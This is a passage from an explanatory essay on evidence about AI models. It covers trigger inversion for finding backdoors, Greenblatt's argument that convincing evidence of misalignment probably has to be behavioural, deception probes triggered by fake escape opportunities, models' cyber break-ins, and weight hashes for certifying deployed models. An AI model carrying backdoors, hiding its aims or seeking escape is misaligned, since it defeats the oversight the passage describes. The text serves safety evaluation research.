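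Trigger inversion can produce the trigger itself. Suppose it finds a phrase, and the model writes insecure code in 48 of 50 answers with the phrase and in none of 50 without it. A sceptic can repeat the comparison with new questions. But this doesn't show that the model has no other triggers, or that anyone planted this one.

A failed search doesn't even support a 3/n bound, because its inputs weren't a random sample of what users will type. An examiner can therefore report only what the search covered and how well the same method has found known triggers in similar models.

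### Whether convincing evidence must end in behaviour

Ryan Greenblatt extends this point from backdoors to misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, he argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to persuade people to take expensive action, such as withdrawing the model.

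Greenblatt imagines that researchers have trained a component to report honestly what a model expects to happen. The component reports that a proposed action would have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but nobody can see how the action would cause harm, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that this would prompt a strong response, even if theory and experiments supported the method extremely well. The same would apply to a deception probe that fires more often when a model gets a fake opportunity to escape. To persuade enough people, the evidence would have to include behaviour they can understand, and even that might not be enough.

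This claim is about persuasion, and Greenblatt still sees several uses for evidence from a model's internals. It can lead researchers to an input on which the model does something plainly bad, although they must avoid searching so hard that they could make any model look misaligned. It can also help them interpret an action that might otherwise pass for a mistake. Developers can use a reliable detector to test ways of preventing misalignment, and staff who trust it can take more precautions. A company might also have committed in advance to act on such a result. Greenblatt makes an exception to the claim for internal evidence that closely predicts behaviour, such as malicious reasoning that researchers could read and use to anticipate what the model does.

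Several readers disagreed with the essay. One argued that researchers don't have to choose between internals and behaviour, because a probe that works well gives them a reason to investigate, and the investigation can produce behavioural evidence. The same reader worried that the essay would discourage useful research. Another compared internal signals to recordings of electrical activity in the brain, which doctors may act on before a patient has symptoms because they know what the patterns tend to precede. This reader suggested that if researchers established a similarly strong link between a probe and misbehaviour in today's models, people might later trust the probe by itself, but conceded that a decision-maker who didn't want to find misalignment could dismiss such a signal more easily than an obvious bad act.

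A third reader thought that the conclusion was probably right but that Greenblatt had relied mostly on intuition. Past campaigns over tobacco, climate change and ozone-damaging chemicals could show what kinds of evidence have led to action. The reader added that internal evidence can still help people who simply want accurate beliefs, and Greenblatt accepts this.

The medical comparison is the most serious challenge, but it depends on many past cases where doctors could compare the recording with what happened to the patient. Examiners of AI models have such cases for planted backdoors and some forms of cheating. They have few or none for a capable model that successfully hides its aims, because nobody would know the right answer. So the comparison supports first using behaviour to establish how reliable a signal is, which is close to Greenblatt's exception. Anthropic's decision to stop its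 cyber evaluations after its models' break-ins also fits the argument, although it doesn't show how the company would have responded to a probe.

### What a hash of the weights certifies

A proof, a bound or a demonstrated trigger concerns the model that someone examined. Anyone applying it to the model people use needs to know that the two are the same. A hash can establish that the weights are the same.

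The examiner computes the SHA-256 hash of the weights file before testing it and publishes the result. The operator later computes the hash of the deployed file. If even one weight has changed, the two hashes will almost certainly differ, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. Comparing the hashes would therefore expose a change such as replacing the weight −10 in f with −4, but it wouldn't show which weight had changed or what the change does.

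Computing a hash is a static check. Matching hashes make it practically certain that two files are identical, but they are not evidence that the model behaves well, because a file with a backdoor also has a valid hash. A match lets the examiner apply evidence about one copy of the model to the deployed copy. If the examiner proved that the last term of f is zero for inputs from 0 to 4, and the hashes match, the proof also holds for the deployed weights.

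The hash detects changes only to the parts of the system that were hashed, so the examiner also has to hash any adapters, the system prompt and the inference code.

A hash mismatch is harder to interpret than a match. Listing the hidden units in a different order changes the hash but not the function the network computes. Converting the weights to a less precise number format also changes the hash and may slightly alter the model's behaviour. The operator can avoid a mismatch from conversion by converting the weights before the examination, so that the examiner tests the exact file that will be deployed.

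Someone also has to compute the hash from the file in use. If the operator only reports a number, outsiders have to trust that it came from the right file. They can't compute the hash themselves through a chat interface, and comparing the deployed model's answers with the tested model's is a poor substitute. Rounding can make identical weights give different answers, and two different models may give the same answers to every prompt anyone has compared.
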